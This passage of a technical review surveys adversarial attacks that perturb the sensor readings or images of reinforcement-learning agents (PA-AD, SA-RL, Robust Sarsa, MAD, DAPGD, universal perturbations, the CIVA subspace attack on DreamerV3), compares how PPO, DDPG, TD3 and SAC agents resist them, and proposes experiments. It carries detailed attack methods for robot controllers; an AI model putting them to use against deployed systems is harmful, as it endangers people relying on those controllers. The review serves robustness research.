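SA-RL has to choose one number for every reading, which becomes hard when there are many. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) introduced PA-AD, which splits the job in two. A "director" network learns by trial and error which action the victim should take, and an "actor", which is an ordinary gradient search, looks for the permitted reading that brings the victim closest to that action â:

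minimise ‖π(s + δ) − â‖ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

In Ant, a four-legged robot, PA-AD's director outputs 8 torques, while SA-RL's network outputs 111 perturbation values. In Walker2d, the numbers are 6 and 17. However, PA-AD needs the victim's weights.

The next table compares these attacks on ordinary PPO agents, each over 50 episodes. Rows marked 2021 come from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, and rows marked 2025 come from Li and colleagues.

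| Task and budget | Year | Natural | Random noise | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 2021 | 3167 | 2101 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| | 2025 | 3081 | 2923 | 756 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 2021 | 4472 | 3007 | 1336 | 1086 | 804 |
| | 2025 | 4662 | 4628 | 1062 | 719 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 2021 | 7117 | 5486 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| | 2025 | 5048 | 4463 | 1049 | −213 | −69 |
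| Ant, 0.15 | 2021 | 5687 | 5261 | 268 | −872 | −2580 |
| | 2025 | 5381 | 5329 | 1097 | −1398 | −3107 |

PA-AD has its clearest advantage over SA-RL in Ant, where the director's smaller task matters most. Robust Sarsa typically almost stops HalfCheetah and Ant, while the learned attackers can make them move backwards, which produces the negative returns.

For Robust Sarsa and SA-RL, the returns reported in the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues are the lowest across different attack settings. The paper describes its full set of tests as hundreds of adversaries per agent. Reporting the lowest returns makes the attacks look slightly stronger than they are, but it can't account for drops of several thousand points.

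### How much random noise costs

In the 2020 tests, the losses from noise in Hopper and Walker2d were each only about twice their standard error. Noise probably did not cause the gain in Humanoid, where the standard deviation of the return was 1074 without perturbation and 87 with noise. This is roughly what would result if five or six of the 50 unperturbed episodes had ended in an early fall and none of the noisy ones had, a difference that chance could just barely explain.

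The later results vary much more for noise than for the strong attacks. In Walker2d, with the same budget, noise reduced the return by 33 per cent in 2021 and by less than 1 per cent in 2025. Different training runs could explain that difference, but not the one in Hopper. The 2020 and 2021 papers seem to have tested the same Hopper agent, since its natural return was 3168 in one and 3167 in the other, with a standard deviation of 542 in both. Robust Sarsa lowered its return to 779 in 2020 and 794 in 2021, but the return under noise was 2915 in 2020 and 2101 in 2021, a gap of more than five standard errors. The noise was probably different, perhaps in its distribution or in how often it changed.

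An attack that beats "random noise" may therefore have beaten a weak or a strong baseline. These papers also appear to draw new noise at every step, so their results can't replace a comparison with a fixed random vector, which is the control a universal perturbation needs.

The 2021 rows fit the rough prediction that noise does relatively worse when there are more readings. Noise caused a loss 35 to 40 per cent as large as the strongest attack's in Hopper and Walker2d, which have 11 and 17 readings, but only 5 per cent as large in Ant, which has 111. The 2025 rows don't show this pattern, with noise causing about 1 per cent of the strongest attack's loss in both Walker2d and Ant.

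### The budget that a fixed vector needed

The V-based attacks that Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues ran on Walker2d and Humanoid agents from the same collection needed a budget of at least 0.2. Robust Sarsa removed about 80 per cent of the return with a budget of 0.05 in Walker2d and 0.075 in Humanoid. The universal perturbation therefore seems to have needed four times the budget in Walker2d and 2.7 times in Humanoid.

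These ratios are indicative at best. Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues did not say how large a drop counts as effective, and 0.2 was the largest budget they tried. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used one budget per task, so a smaller one might have been nearly as damaging. The two groups may also have tested different agents from the collection. Most importantly, the comparison changes two things at once, because Robust Sarsa recomputes δ at every step and also uses a better loss. Setting out the Walker2d results by both factors makes the gap in the evidence plain:

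| Loss | δ recomputed at every step | δ fixed |
|---|---|---|
| V critic | 0.7% drop at ε = 0.05, needs about 0.2 to be effective | needs about 0.2 to be effective |
| Q critic trained on the victim | 80% drop at ε = 0.05 | no result |

With the V critic, using a fixed vector seems to have weakened the attack only slightly. FGSM, which recomputes the perturbation at every step, also needed a budget of about 0.2, and the universal perturbation overtook it at 0.12. Changing the critic while keeping the same budget increased the drop in performance from almost nothing to 80 per cent. The large budget was therefore probably due more to the poor loss than to the fixed vector.

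However, recomputing the perturbation at every step helps little if the loss points in the wrong direction. Using a fixed vector could therefore weaken the attack much more with a good critic than it did with a bad critic.

### Attacks on the whole action distribution

Newer attacks change the loss again. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* argues that an attack on one sampled action is wasteful, because a policy with continuous actions can often pick a neighbouring action that works as well. Its attack, DAPGD, pushes the whole distribution of actions away from the original by maximising the Bhattacharyya distance,

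−ln ∫ √( π(a | s + δ) · π(a | s) ) da

which is zero for identical distributions and grows as their overlap shrinks.

The victims were simulated racing cars in Safety Gymnasium, a set of tasks with hazards to avoid. They had trained with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO. With a budget of 0.1, DAPGD lowered the average reward from 26.0 to 20.0 (23 per cent) in reaching a goal, from 42.1 to 33.4 (21 per cent) in driving in circles, and from 9.1 to 5.4 (41 per cent) in pressing buttons. FGSM lowered it by 11, 3 and 18 per cent respectively.

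The paper reports that DAPGD reduced reward by 18.67 per cent more than the best competing attack, on average. That average depends heavily on the button task, where the margin was 45 per cent. In the other two tasks it was about 5 and 6 per cent.

The choice of distance may matter less than the paper suggests. For two normal distributions with means μ(s) and μ(s + δ) and the same covariance Σ, the Bhattacharyya distance is

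⅛ (μ(s + δ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s + δ) − μ(s))

This is a quarter of the KL divergence, so the same perturbation maximizes both it and the MAD loss. DAPGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the factor of a quarter has no effect on the attack. If the agents' covariance was the same in every state, as is common with TRPO, DAPGD and the KL version in the paper's comparison were the same attack, and any difference between their results was due to chance.

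### Perturbations correlated over time

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AAT, an attack closer to universal perturbations. AAT uses a transformer, a network that processes sequences, to generate each perturbation from the recent states, actions and perturbations. The transformer learns from recorded attacks. An estimate of how much more damage each perturbation did than expected steers it towards the effective ones.

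They tested AAT in the DeepMind Control Suite, on agents trained with D4PG, a relative of DDPG. The budget limits the Euclidean length of δ, so it isn't comparable with those above. AAT was the strongest attack in their white-box tests there, and they show the results in a graph. Across all their experiments, they report that AAT outperformed earlier attacks that learn from reward by about 3 per cent. The margin was much larger in the Atari game Breakout, where a PPO agent's score fell from 427 to 7 under AAT and to 66 under PA-AD.

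The theory of the state-adversarial process shows that the strongest adversary needs no memory against a frozen policy that acts only on the current observation. Against such a policy, the history can make a good perturbation easier to find, but correlation over time doesn't make the perturbation stronger in itself. AAT also differs from its competitors in its network, training data and loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correlation.

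In *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) study correlation because, they argue, real errors are usually linked from one moment to the next, while earlier work on robust training mostly assumed independent noise. A miscalibrated sensor is the extreme case, since its error is the same at every step.

### Could a fixed vector do as much?

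At a budget of 0.05 in Walker2d, the strongest attack in these tests removed 93 per cent of the return, and noise removed between 1 and 33 per cent. These results do not rule out a universal perturbation with an effect anywhere between those of noise and the strongest attack, or even weaker than noise.

The answer for Hopper could be near the top. Under SA-RL, the Hopper agent of Li and colleagues had a return of 79 with a standard deviation of only 2. Hopper earns about 1 per step for staying upright, so unless it was moving backwards, it fell within about 80 steps, or 0.64 seconds, and in much the same way every time. An attacker who needs so little time has few chances to benefit from changing δ, and a constant error might well cause the same fall. The argument is weaker for HalfCheetah and Ant, where the attacker has to keep the robot moving backwards for much of the episode, through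 many strides, to get a strongly negative return.

Attacks limited by ‖δ‖∞ tend to push each reading to +ε or −ε, so as a quick check, an experimenter could save the perturbations from an existing attack and count how often the sign of the perturbation to each reading changes. A fixed vector that uses the most common sign for each reading should do nearly as well as the recomputed perturbations if most signs rarely change, but probably won't if they flip with every stride.

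SA-RL would also be easy to adapt. If the attacking network receives no input, it can output only a single vector, so training it on the reversed reward directly searches for a universal perturbation. In Walker2d this means choosing 17 numbers, without a critic or the victim's weights. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* offers another starting point. Its attack first learns a model of how the body moves, and it did more damage than attacks without such a model in four MuJoCo domains, including Walker and Humanoid. An attacker could use such a model to predict how a constant error builds up over many steps, which no single-step loss captures.

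The policy-based search in *CIVA* is the closest existing method to a universal version of MAD, although it was designed for agents that take images as input. It repeatedly moves δ by the sign of the average gradient over a batch of recorded observations. The published version starts from δ = 0, but with a KL loss it would need to start from a random vector.

Some schemes fall between a fixed vector and a fully state-dependent one. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* describes CopyCAT, which precomputes one perturbation for each action the attacker might want and then only has to choose among them. For a walking robot, the equivalent might be a handful of vectors for different phases of the stride.

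The most informative experiment would limit how fast the perturbation may change:

‖δ_t − δ_{t−1}‖∞ ≤ η

At η = 0 the perturbation is universal, and at η = 2ε the attacker has as much freedom as in SA-RL. Running the same learned attack on the same victims at several values of η, with ε held constant, would directly measure how much an attacker loses by keeping the vector fixed.

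## Do PPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC differ in vulnerability?

Nobody seems to have applied one fixed perturbation vector to agents trained with different algorithms. Tekgul and Marchal, for instance, attacked only PPO agents in MuJoCo. Existing comparisons use perturbations recomputed at every step, random noise, or a single displacement of the robot's body. Individual agents differ greatly in vulnerability in these tests, but the ranking of the algorithms changes with the task and sometimes with the attack.

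### PPO and DDPG under the same five attacks

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues ran the same five attacks on ordinary PPO and DDPG agents in Hopper and Walker2d, with the same budget for both algorithms (0.075 in Hopper, 0.05 in Walker2d). The table gives the relative drop in return, calculated from their figures.

| Perturbation | Hopper, PPO | Hopper, DDPG | Walker2d, PPO | Walker2d, DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
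| Random noise | 8.0% | 6.5% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Critic attack | 43.2% | 24.2% | 0.7% | 30.4% |
| MAD | 52.5% | 16.9% | 3.3% | 16.4% |
| Robust Sarsa | 75.4% | 81.6% | 80.2% | 48.7% |
| Robust Sarsa and MAD combined | 76.8% | 37.7% | 79.9% | 57.8% |

Under the strongest attack in each column, DDPG is slightly more vulnerable than PPO in Hopper (82 against 77 per cent) and much less vulnerable in Walker2d (58 against 80 per cent). Using MAD alone would reverse both conclusions, because under that attack PPO lost three times as much as DDPG in Hopper, and DDPG lost five times as much as PPO in Walker2d.

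The gap in Walker2d mostly reflects how well the agents walked without an attack. The PPO agent had a natural return of 4620 with a standard deviation of 38, while the DDPG agent had 1870 with a standard deviation of 1418. Under the strongest attack, their returns were 914 and 790, a difference smaller than its standard error. Suppose an attack makes any agent fall once its return reaches about 800. An agent with a natural return of 1870 then loses 57 per cent, and one with 4620 loses 83 per cent. These losses are close to the measured drops, even though the two agents in this example are equally easy to topple.

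The PPO and DDPG agents both trained for two million steps with a discount factor of 0.99, and each test ran for 50 episodes. But the PPO policy had two hidden layers of 64 units, while the DDPG policy had hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. In Walker2d, that gives the PPO policy about 5,700 parameters and the DDPG policy about 129,000. The critic attack also used a loss based on V for PPO and Q for DDPG, so the results in that row of the table reflect differences between the attacks as much as differences between the agents.

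Each column describes a single trained agent. Zhang and colleagues also attacked at least 15 PPO agents and 11 DDPG agents per task. Those results would be a much better basis for comparing the algorithms, but they show the spread only in box plots.

### PPO and SAC on four tasks

Tests of this kind included SAC only later. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) attacked ordinary PPO and SAC agents with random noise, MAD, a critic attack, Robust Sarsa, and the learned attackers SA-RL and PA-AD. They trained each learned attacker once with PPO and once with SAC, so that both types of agent faced both versions.

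| Task and budget | Victim | Natural return | Random noise | Lowest return | Largest relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | PPO | 3018 | 3122 | 871 | 71% |
| | SAC | 3199 | 3213 | 2979 | 7% |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | PPO | 3895 | 3953 | 540 | 86% |
| | SAC | 5866 | 5601 | 337 | 94% |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | PPO | 5917 | 5674 | −128 | 102% |
| | SAC | 10985 | 6411 | −51 | 100% |
| Ant, 0.15 | PPO | 5628 | 5586 | −404 | 107% |
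| | SAC | 6583 | 996 | −1953 | 130% |

The SAC agent was far more robust than the PPO agent in Hopper but far more fragile in Ant, where random noise alone removed 85 per cent of its return and hardly affected PPO. In Walker2d and HalfCheetah, both agents lost nearly all of their return to the strongest attack, and the differences between their lowest returns are within sampling error for 20 episodes.

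On HalfCheetah, whether SAC or PPO does better depends on the measure. Noise reduced the SAC agent's return by 42 per cent and the PPO agent's by only 4 per cent, but the SAC agent's return under noise was still higher. An engineer choosing a controller for a robot with noisy sensors would pick SAC here, but might not if they wanted predictable behaviour.

On Ant, a universal perturbation that cut this SAC agent's return by 80 per cent would show very little, because undirected noise does as much. That noise seems to have changed at every step, though, so a fixed random vector might do more or less damage.

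The comparison is uneven. PPO trained for 10 million steps in Ant and 5 million in the other three tasks, while SAC trained for 0.5 to 3 million. Nakanishi and colleagues also used a version of PPO with an LSTM, a network that remembers earlier observations, wherever the published code included one. SAC had the higher natural return in all four tasks. Each row covers only the agent from the median seed.

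Two other benchmarks include both PPO and SAC. Gu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.15 to the agents' observations in HalfCheetah. Both algorithms did worse with noise, but the results are learning curves without numerical returns, so they do not support a ranking. PPO's performance fell particularly quickly when the noise was added only after training.

*RoAd-RL* compares PPO and SAC in LunarLander, where the agent lands a small spacecraft. Its score is the area under the curve of return against attack budget, divided by the area without an attack, so 1 means no loss. SAC scored 0.97 under FGSM but 0.59 under an attack with ten gradient steps. PPO scored between 1.28 and 1.47, which would mean the attacks improved its return. *RoAd-RL* attributes this to PPO's weak baseline, since its best return in training was 122.5 and SAC's was 286.0.

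The attack budgets in LunarLander were not equal either. The attacker could change each of the eight readings by ε against the PPO agent, which chose from a short list of actions, but had to keep the whole perturbation within a Euclidean length of ε against the SAC agent, which had continuous actions. The perturbation against PPO could therefore be up to √8, or about 2.8, times as long. SAC still lost more under its tighter limit, but the PPO agent could hardly land even before the attack, so its performance had little room to fall.

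### The few results for TD3

The only figures for ordinary TD3 agents in these comparisons come from *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), which tested displacements of the robot itself instead of changes to its readings. The researchers took a state from a normal run, moved its coordinates by up to ε, and let the policy continue with correct readings. They used Bayesian optimisation to search for displacements that led to a failure, such as Ant's body sinking below a height of 0.26. The tests ran in PyBullet, another physics simulator.

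The table gives the percentage of displaced runs that ended in failure, with random displacements and with the search.

| Algorithm | Ant, random | Ant, search | HalfCheetah, random | HalfCheetah, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.42 | 4.43 | 1.63 | 11.84 |
| PPO | 1.47 | 11.78 | 0.38 | 4.68 |
| SAC | 2.82 | 14.83 | 4.40 | 5.88 |
| TD3 | 5.79 | 12.79 | no result | no result |

When the search chose the displacement, DDPG failed least often of these algorithms in Ant and most often in HalfCheetah. With random displacements, DDPG again failed least often in Ant, but SAC failed most often in HalfCheetah. TD3 failed about as often as PPO and SAC when the search chose the displacement, but much more often than either when the displacement was random. Compared with random displacements, the search roughly doubled TD3's failure rate and multiplied DDPG's by ten. This TD3 agent therefore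 seems to have been fragile in general, rather than weak in a few directions that only a search could find.

All the agents came from a public collection, one for each algorithm and task, and every agent in a task was tested with the same ε. The test is a reasonably fair comparison of how well the agents recover from a small push. It is weaker evidence of how they handle a persistent false reading, because the displaced robot immediately observes its true state again and can correct its posture.

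*Towards Robust Policy* (2024) covers TD3-BC, a relative of TD3 that learns from a fixed set of recordings instead of by trial and error. It reports results for agents with a defence, and one such HalfCheetah agent's score still fell from 80.7 to 22.3 under the strongest of four perturbations. Other tests of TD3 perturb its motor commands.

### What might cause the differences

#### Natural return and normalisation

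Natural return has the clearest effect on the published percentages, as the Walker2d example shows. It may also affect the attack itself, because a faster robot's readings probably vary more, so a normalised budget allows larger physical errors. In HalfCheetah, the SAC agent had almost twice the return of the PPO agent, mostly because it ran faster. If its velocity readings also had about twice the spread, the same ε of 0.15 allowed velocity errors about twice as large. Attacking both agents with the same errors in radians and metres per second would be an easy test of this, but none of these comparisons includes it.

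#### Smoothness and network size

A policy is smooth if small changes in the observation cause only small changes in the action. Smoothness is the only proposed cause with direct experimental support, because Nakanishi and colleagues varied it within a single algorithm. When they added a penalty on changes in the action to SAC in Walker2d, its lowest return rose from 337 to 5180 and its natural return barely changed (5866 and 5840). This effect is far larger than any difference between PPO and SAC in the same task.

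It is unknown whether ordinary PPO policies are smoother than DDPG policies. For Hopper, Zhang and colleagues calculated that a permitted perturbation could move the DDPG agent's action by a Euclidean distance of at most 2.61 on average. For PPO, they give an upper bound of 32.2 on the KL divergence. With a fixed covariance, this corresponds to a shift of √(2 × 32.2), or about 8, standard deviations of the policy's own randomness. The two bounds would be equal if PPO's standard deviation were about 0.33 for every motor. Without the actual standard deviation, the bounds don't show which policy is smoother.

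The DDPG policy had about 23 times as many parameters as the PPO policy, and this could affect vulnerability by changing how sharply the policy's actions respond to small changes in its observations. But a larger network does not necessarily respond more sharply, and no test here varies network size while keeping the algorithm the same.

#### The entropy bonus

SAC's training objective rewards randomness as well as performance:

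maximise Σ [ r_t + α · H(π(·|s_t)) ]

H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the action distribution is, and α sets its weight. An agent that trains with highly random actions has to find a gait that tolerates slightly wrong torques. Since a false reading also produces slightly wrong torques, the entropy bonus might protect the agent from observation attacks too.

Nakanishi and colleagues conjecture that maximum-entropy training, which SAC uses, helps protect agents against perturbed observations. They cite a 2022 proof by Eysenbach and Levine that such training gives some robustness to changes in the dynamics and the reward, and argue that a perturbed observation can look to the agent like a change in the dynamics. They also write that SAC variants, including ordinary SAC, tend to be robust in Hopper and Walker2d. Their table supports this for Hopper, but the ordinary SAC agent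 in Walker2d lost 94 per cent of its return. The collapse in Ant under plain noise is also hard to reconcile with a general protective effect. Training SAC with and without the entropy bonus would test the idea directly.

#### Random or deterministic actions

In theory, randomness can help. Zhang and colleagues prove that in some environments with an adversary, a random policy beats every deterministic one. In their three-state example, the adversary can reduce the reward of the policy that is optimal without an attack to zero, but a policy that ignores its observations and acts at random still earns some reward.

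PPO's randomness may not protect a walking robot. PPO adds noise around a mean action, and a false reading shifts the mean. Over many steps the noise largely averages out, but a consistent shift in the mean remains. An experimenter could test this without retraining by running the same PPO or SAC agent twice under the same perturbation, once with sampled actions and once with the mean action.

#### The critic that comes with the algorithm

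A white-box attacker gets a trained Q critic with a SAC agent, but only a state-value function, V, with a PPO agent. In Walker2d, the critic attack removed 39 per cent of the SAC agent's return and 1 per cent of the PPO agent's. Nakanishi and colleagues also find SAC variants more sensitive to this attack and attribute this to the Q critic. The difference matters to an attacker with little time, but it comes from the critic supplied with each agent, and an attacker can use Robust Sarsa to train a Q critic for a PPO agent.

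#### The task

The task often matters more than the algorithm. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) found that ordinary PPO agents in HalfCheetah resisted MAD attacks up to a budget of 0.075 even better than robustly trained agents did, and described the environment as naturally robust. With twice that budget, Nakanishi and colleagues used learned attackers to make a PPO agent run backwards.

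### Transfer from one agent to another

If agents trained with different algorithms share weaknesses, an attacker can compute a perturbation on one and use it on another. Huang and colleagues tested this on Atari games in 2017. Perturbations did the most damage to the agent they were computed on, less to another agent trained with the same algorithm, and least to one trained with a different algorithm. Even across algorithms, they lowered the score significantly in most games.

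A drop in score after transfer doesn't prove that the agents share a weakness, because any noise might have caused it. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that small random noise alone hurt agents playing Pong, so its later experiments used only DQN and PPO victims trained with random noise. (DQN learns the value of each action in a short list and picks the best.) Perturbations computed on substitute models still reduced the victims' performance.

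The evidence is thinner for simulated robots. Xiong and colleagues compared agents trained with different algorithms on the same robot, measuring what share of the displacements that made one agent fail also made another fail. But they point out that some displaced states may be impossible for any policy to recover from. Every agent would fail from those states regardless of its algorithm, so these shared failures would reveal nothing about the algorithms.

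*ARB4WM* (2026) tested transfer between agents from the Dreamer family, which learn a model of their environment, on an easy Reacher task in the DeepMind Control Suite. It reports an average "transfer drop" of about 0.76 for perturbations from one member of the family and 0.55 for those from another. Attacks aimed at the value estimate and at the policy's entropy transferred best. The transfer drop is measured from the maximum score of 1000 instead of the victim's natural score, so an agent that normally scores 900 would show a drop of 0.1 without any attack. The agents are also closely related, so the result provides little evidence about transfer from PPO to SAC.

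Universal perturbations would make transfer between agents simple to study in Walker2d, because each attack is a list of 17 numbers. If every number is +ε or −ε, an experimenter can count the signs that two agents' vectors share. Two random vectors would agree on 13 or more signs about 2.5 per cent of the time. For a linear loss that depends equally on all the readings, another agent's vector that matched 13 of the victim's signs would do (13 − 4)/17, or 53 per cent, of the damage of the victim's own vector. The attacker should store the vector in metres and radians, because two agents may normalise their readings differently.

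Two agents with different gaits could still be vulnerable to the same vector by chance, or have similar vectors that do different amounts of harm. The final test therefore has to be the return that the second agent earns.

### An experiment that would isolate the algorithm

A fair test would train all four algorithms on the same version of each task, with the same network and the same fixed normalisation. The experimenter could compute the means and standard deviations from pooled recordings before training and keep them fixed, so that every victim faces the same physical errors. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses part of this design to compare robust training methods, with two layers of 64 units and two million steps throughout. DDPG or SAC might learn badly with such a small network, so repeating the experiment with a larger one would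 be sensible.

Natural return is harder to equalise. One solution is to save each agent at regular intervals during training and test the first version that reaches a set return, say 3000 in Walker2d. This would compare a partly trained SAC agent with a fully trained PPO agent, so the fully trained versions need testing too. The experimenter should also report training runs that never reach that return, since leaving them out would make an unreliable algorithm look better than it is.

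The attack has to treat the algorithms alike, so it cannot use the victim's own critic. For a universal perturbation, the experimenter can search directly for the vector that gives the lowest return, using the same number of candidates and episodes for every victim, and then test that vector on fresh episodes. A few hundred fixed random vectors of the same size would serve as the control. Schott and colleagues describe a gradient attack that would also suit all four algorithms, because it needs only the policy. It perturbs the observation to move the action towards a randomly chosen target.

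The number of agents matters more than the number of episodes. Suppose the score S, where 1 means no loss and 0 means no better than a random policy, has a standard deviation of 0.2 between training runs. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 between two algorithms at the usual 5 per cent level, the experimenter needs about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.2 / 0.15)² ≈ 28

agents per algorithm. With 10 agents each, only differences of about 0.25 would be detectable with the same reliability. Comparing every pair of algorithms requires somewhat more agents, to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm.

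Training additional SAC agents without the entropy bonus would test the most popular explanation for SAC's robustness, which is that the bonus causes it. Applying each agent's perturbation to all the other agents could also show how well perturbations transfer, by comparing the average damage between agents trained with the same algorithm to the average damage between agents trained with different ones.

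## Agents that act from images, and policies learned from demonstrations

In Walker2d, a universal perturbation is a list of 17 numbers added to the agent's joint readings. For an agent that sees 64 by 64 colour images instead, it is a faint pattern of 12,288 numbers added to every frame. The larger input should help the attacker, because by the rough √n rule for linear functions, a well-chosen pattern has about 111 times the effect of random signs, compared with about 4 times for the joint readings. Many image-based agents also have a memory, so an error in one frame can affect how they interpret later ones.

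### A fixed pattern against DreamerV3

*CIVA* tested a universal perturbation on DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on trajectories generated by that model. During an episode, an encoder compresses each image, and a recurrent network combines the result with information from earlier frames to form an internal state. The policy chooses the torques from this state, and the critic estimates the state's value.

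The attacker trains the pattern δ before the test:

1. Record images from the frozen victim's normal behaviour.
2. For a batch of these images, average the gradient of the KL divergence between the victim's action distributions with and without δ.
3. Move each value of δ one step in the direction of the gradient's sign, and trim it to the budget.
4. Repeat for all batches, several times over.

This gradient is zero at δ = 0, where the algorithm as printed starts, so something else presumably moved δ away from zero, such as the random sampling in DreamerV3's internal state.

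The main test used the DeepMind Control Suite's walker with a budget of 24 out of 255 brightness levels. The table also gives results for Pong and for Crafter, a survival game. Illusory is a per-frame attack that penalises implausible-looking images, and the subspace attack is the paper's own method.

| Attack | Walker return | Relative drop | Change in action (KL) | Pong score | Crafter return |
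|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 952 | | | 21 | 10.1 |
| MAD | 935 | 1.8% | 0.75 | 7 | 8.1 |
| Illusory | 795 | 16.5% | 1.02 | 16 | 8.1 |
| PA-AD | 787 | 17.4% | 1.35 | 17 | 8.1 |
| DAPGD | 773 | 18.8% | 0.78 | 19 | 9.1 |
| Universal perturbation | 731 | 23.3% | 1.00 | 18 | 7.1 |
| Subspace attack | 704 | 26.1% | 1.13 | 3 | 7.1 |

On the walker, the fixed pattern did more damage than four attacks that could change at every frame. In Crafter it tied for the most damage, but in Pong only DAPGD did less damage.

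The walker percentages slightly understate the attacks' effect, because every attack began at step 200 of 1000. The walker earns at most 1 point per step, so it earned at most 200 points before the attack. Over the attacked steps alone, the universal perturbation removed 28 or 29 per cent of the return, and the subspace attack removed 31 to 33 per cent.

These two attacks differ by 27 points, and each mean comes from five episodes with no reported spread. If single returns had a standard deviation of 43, the standard error of the difference would also be 27, so the order of the attacks could easily be due to chance. The Pong scores are all whole numbers, so either they barely varied between episodes or the table rounds them. If the six scores under attack were unrounded means of five varying results, all six would be whole numbers only about once in 15,000 times.

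MAD's result on the walker is also suspicious. MAD searches at every frame for the largest KL divergence, yet it produced the smallest divergence of the six attacks. Even a fixed pattern trained on the same kind of loss produced a larger divergence.

### Thirty-two directions out of 12,288

The subspace attack falls between a universal perturbation and an unrestricted per-frame attack. The attacker starts with 600 frames from a normal run and takes eight gradient steps on each to find a perturbation that lowers the critic's estimate. The attacker then stacks the 600 perturbations into a matrix and uses a singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of their total squared size. According to *CIVA*, 32 directions accounted for over 95 per cent of this total in every task. If the perturbations had been equally large and at right angles to each other, 32 directions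 would have accounted for about 5 per cent.

During the episode, the attacker adjusts only 32 coefficients, one for each direction. They also change slowly, because each new setting is three quarters the old one and one quarter the newly computed one:

α_t = 0.75 · α_{t−1} + 0.25 · α*_t

A universal perturbation is the extreme case, with one direction and a fixed coefficient. A single vector's effectiveness therefore depends partly on how much of the total the first direction accounts for, but the paper reports only the total for all 32 directions.

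The paper gives two reasons for the small number of directions. The first is that every gradient passes back through the encoder, so at a given frame it can only combine as many pixel patterns as the internal state has dimensions. But those patterns change with the image, so this alone does not limit the number of directions across 600 frames. The second reason is that successive frames look alike. A walker also repeats its stride, which may explain some of the low dimensionality.

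Several variants of the attack show which of its parts matter on the walker. The image similarity score is 1 when the perturbed image is identical to the original.

| Version | Relative drop | Change in action (KL) | Image similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 26.1% | 1.13 | 0.71 |
| Without smoothing | 26.8% | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| All pixels free, without smoothing | 12.6% | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 32 random directions | 6.9% | 0.06 | 0.61 |
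| Directions from predicted reward, not value | 4.8% | 1.05 | 0.83 |

With random directions, the images changed at least as much as under the full method, but the walker lost only 6.9 per cent. The paper has no random-noise control, and this is the nearest substitute. This result suggests that most of the 23 per cent loss under the universal perturbation was an adversarial effect, though a fixed random pattern would have been a better test.

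Restricting the attack to the subspace doubled the damage, although the unrestricted attack could have produced the same perturbations. The restriction must have made good perturbations easier to find in eight steps. The unrestricted attack also changed the images much less, so it may not have used as much of its perturbation budget.

The attack in the last row changed the actions nearly as much as the full method did but barely reduced the walker's performance. This is another reason not to use the change in action as a measure of harm.

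### What memory does to a changing perturbation

*CIVA* attributes the weakness of per-frame attacks to DreamerV3's memory. A simple running average shows the idea. Suppose the memory h keeps 90 per cent of its old value at each frame and takes 10 per cent from the new input x:

h′ = 0.9h + 0.1x

A constant error of ε eventually shifts h by the full ε. An error whose sign is random at each frame shifts it by only about 0.23ε, and one that alternates between +ε and −ε shifts it by 0.05ε. A universal perturbation shifts h in the same direction at every frame, so this kind of memory gives no protection against it. In DreamerV3, a trained network determines what the memory keeps, so the example shows only the direction of the effect, not its size.

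The paper's own results give little support to this explanation. Removing the smoothing made the perturbation change nearly three times as fast, but the damage rose slightly. Among the per-frame attacks, PA-AD's perturbations changed the most from frame to frame. They changed about twice as much as MAD's and did nine times as much damage.

*ARB4WM* tested the effect of memory more directly by perturbing only some frames. The next table shows results for R2-Dreamer, one of its four Dreamer-type agents, averaged over four Control Suite tasks. Each score is the area under the curve of return against perturbation budget, for budgets from 0 to 0.12 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. A score of 1 would mean the maximum return at every budget. The policy attack maximises the KL divergence, as MAD does, and the value attack lowers the critic's estimate.

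| Frames perturbed | Random noise | Policy attack | Value attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.912 | 0.487 | 0.442 |
| First half of the episode | 0.935 | 0.692 | 0.678 |
| Second half | 0.936 | 0.749 | 0.737 |
| Every second frame | 0.922 | 0.719 | 0.678 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.954 | 0.933 | 0.890 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.962 | 0.950 | 0.940 |

If the score without any attack is roughly 0.96 and damage is proportional to the number of perturbed frames, the agent would score about 0.70 under the value attack when every second frame is perturbed, 0.83 for every fourth and 0.87 for every sixth. The measured scores are slightly lower than this for every second frame and clearly higher for every fourth or sixth. A few consecutive clean frames therefore seem to let the agent recover, as the running average would suggest, but a universal perturbation is applied to every frame.

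Attacks on the first half of the episode did more damage than attacks on the second. *ARB4WM* takes this as evidence that early errors stay in the agent's memory. But the attack's effects on the body also persist. A walker that is lying on the ground when the attack stops has to get up, even if its memory contains no errors. Replacing the memory at the midpoint with one computed from unperturbed images would separate the two effects.

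### Stronger per-frame attacks

The universal perturbation's lead over the per-frame attacks is less impressive because those attacks were weak. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SEBA*, attacked agents trained with DrQ-SAC, a version of SAC for images that has no recurrent memory. With a budget of 8/255, a third of the one used against DreamerV3, MAD lowered the return on the same walker task by 84 per cent, from 944 to 150, compared with 1.8 per cent for DreamerV3.

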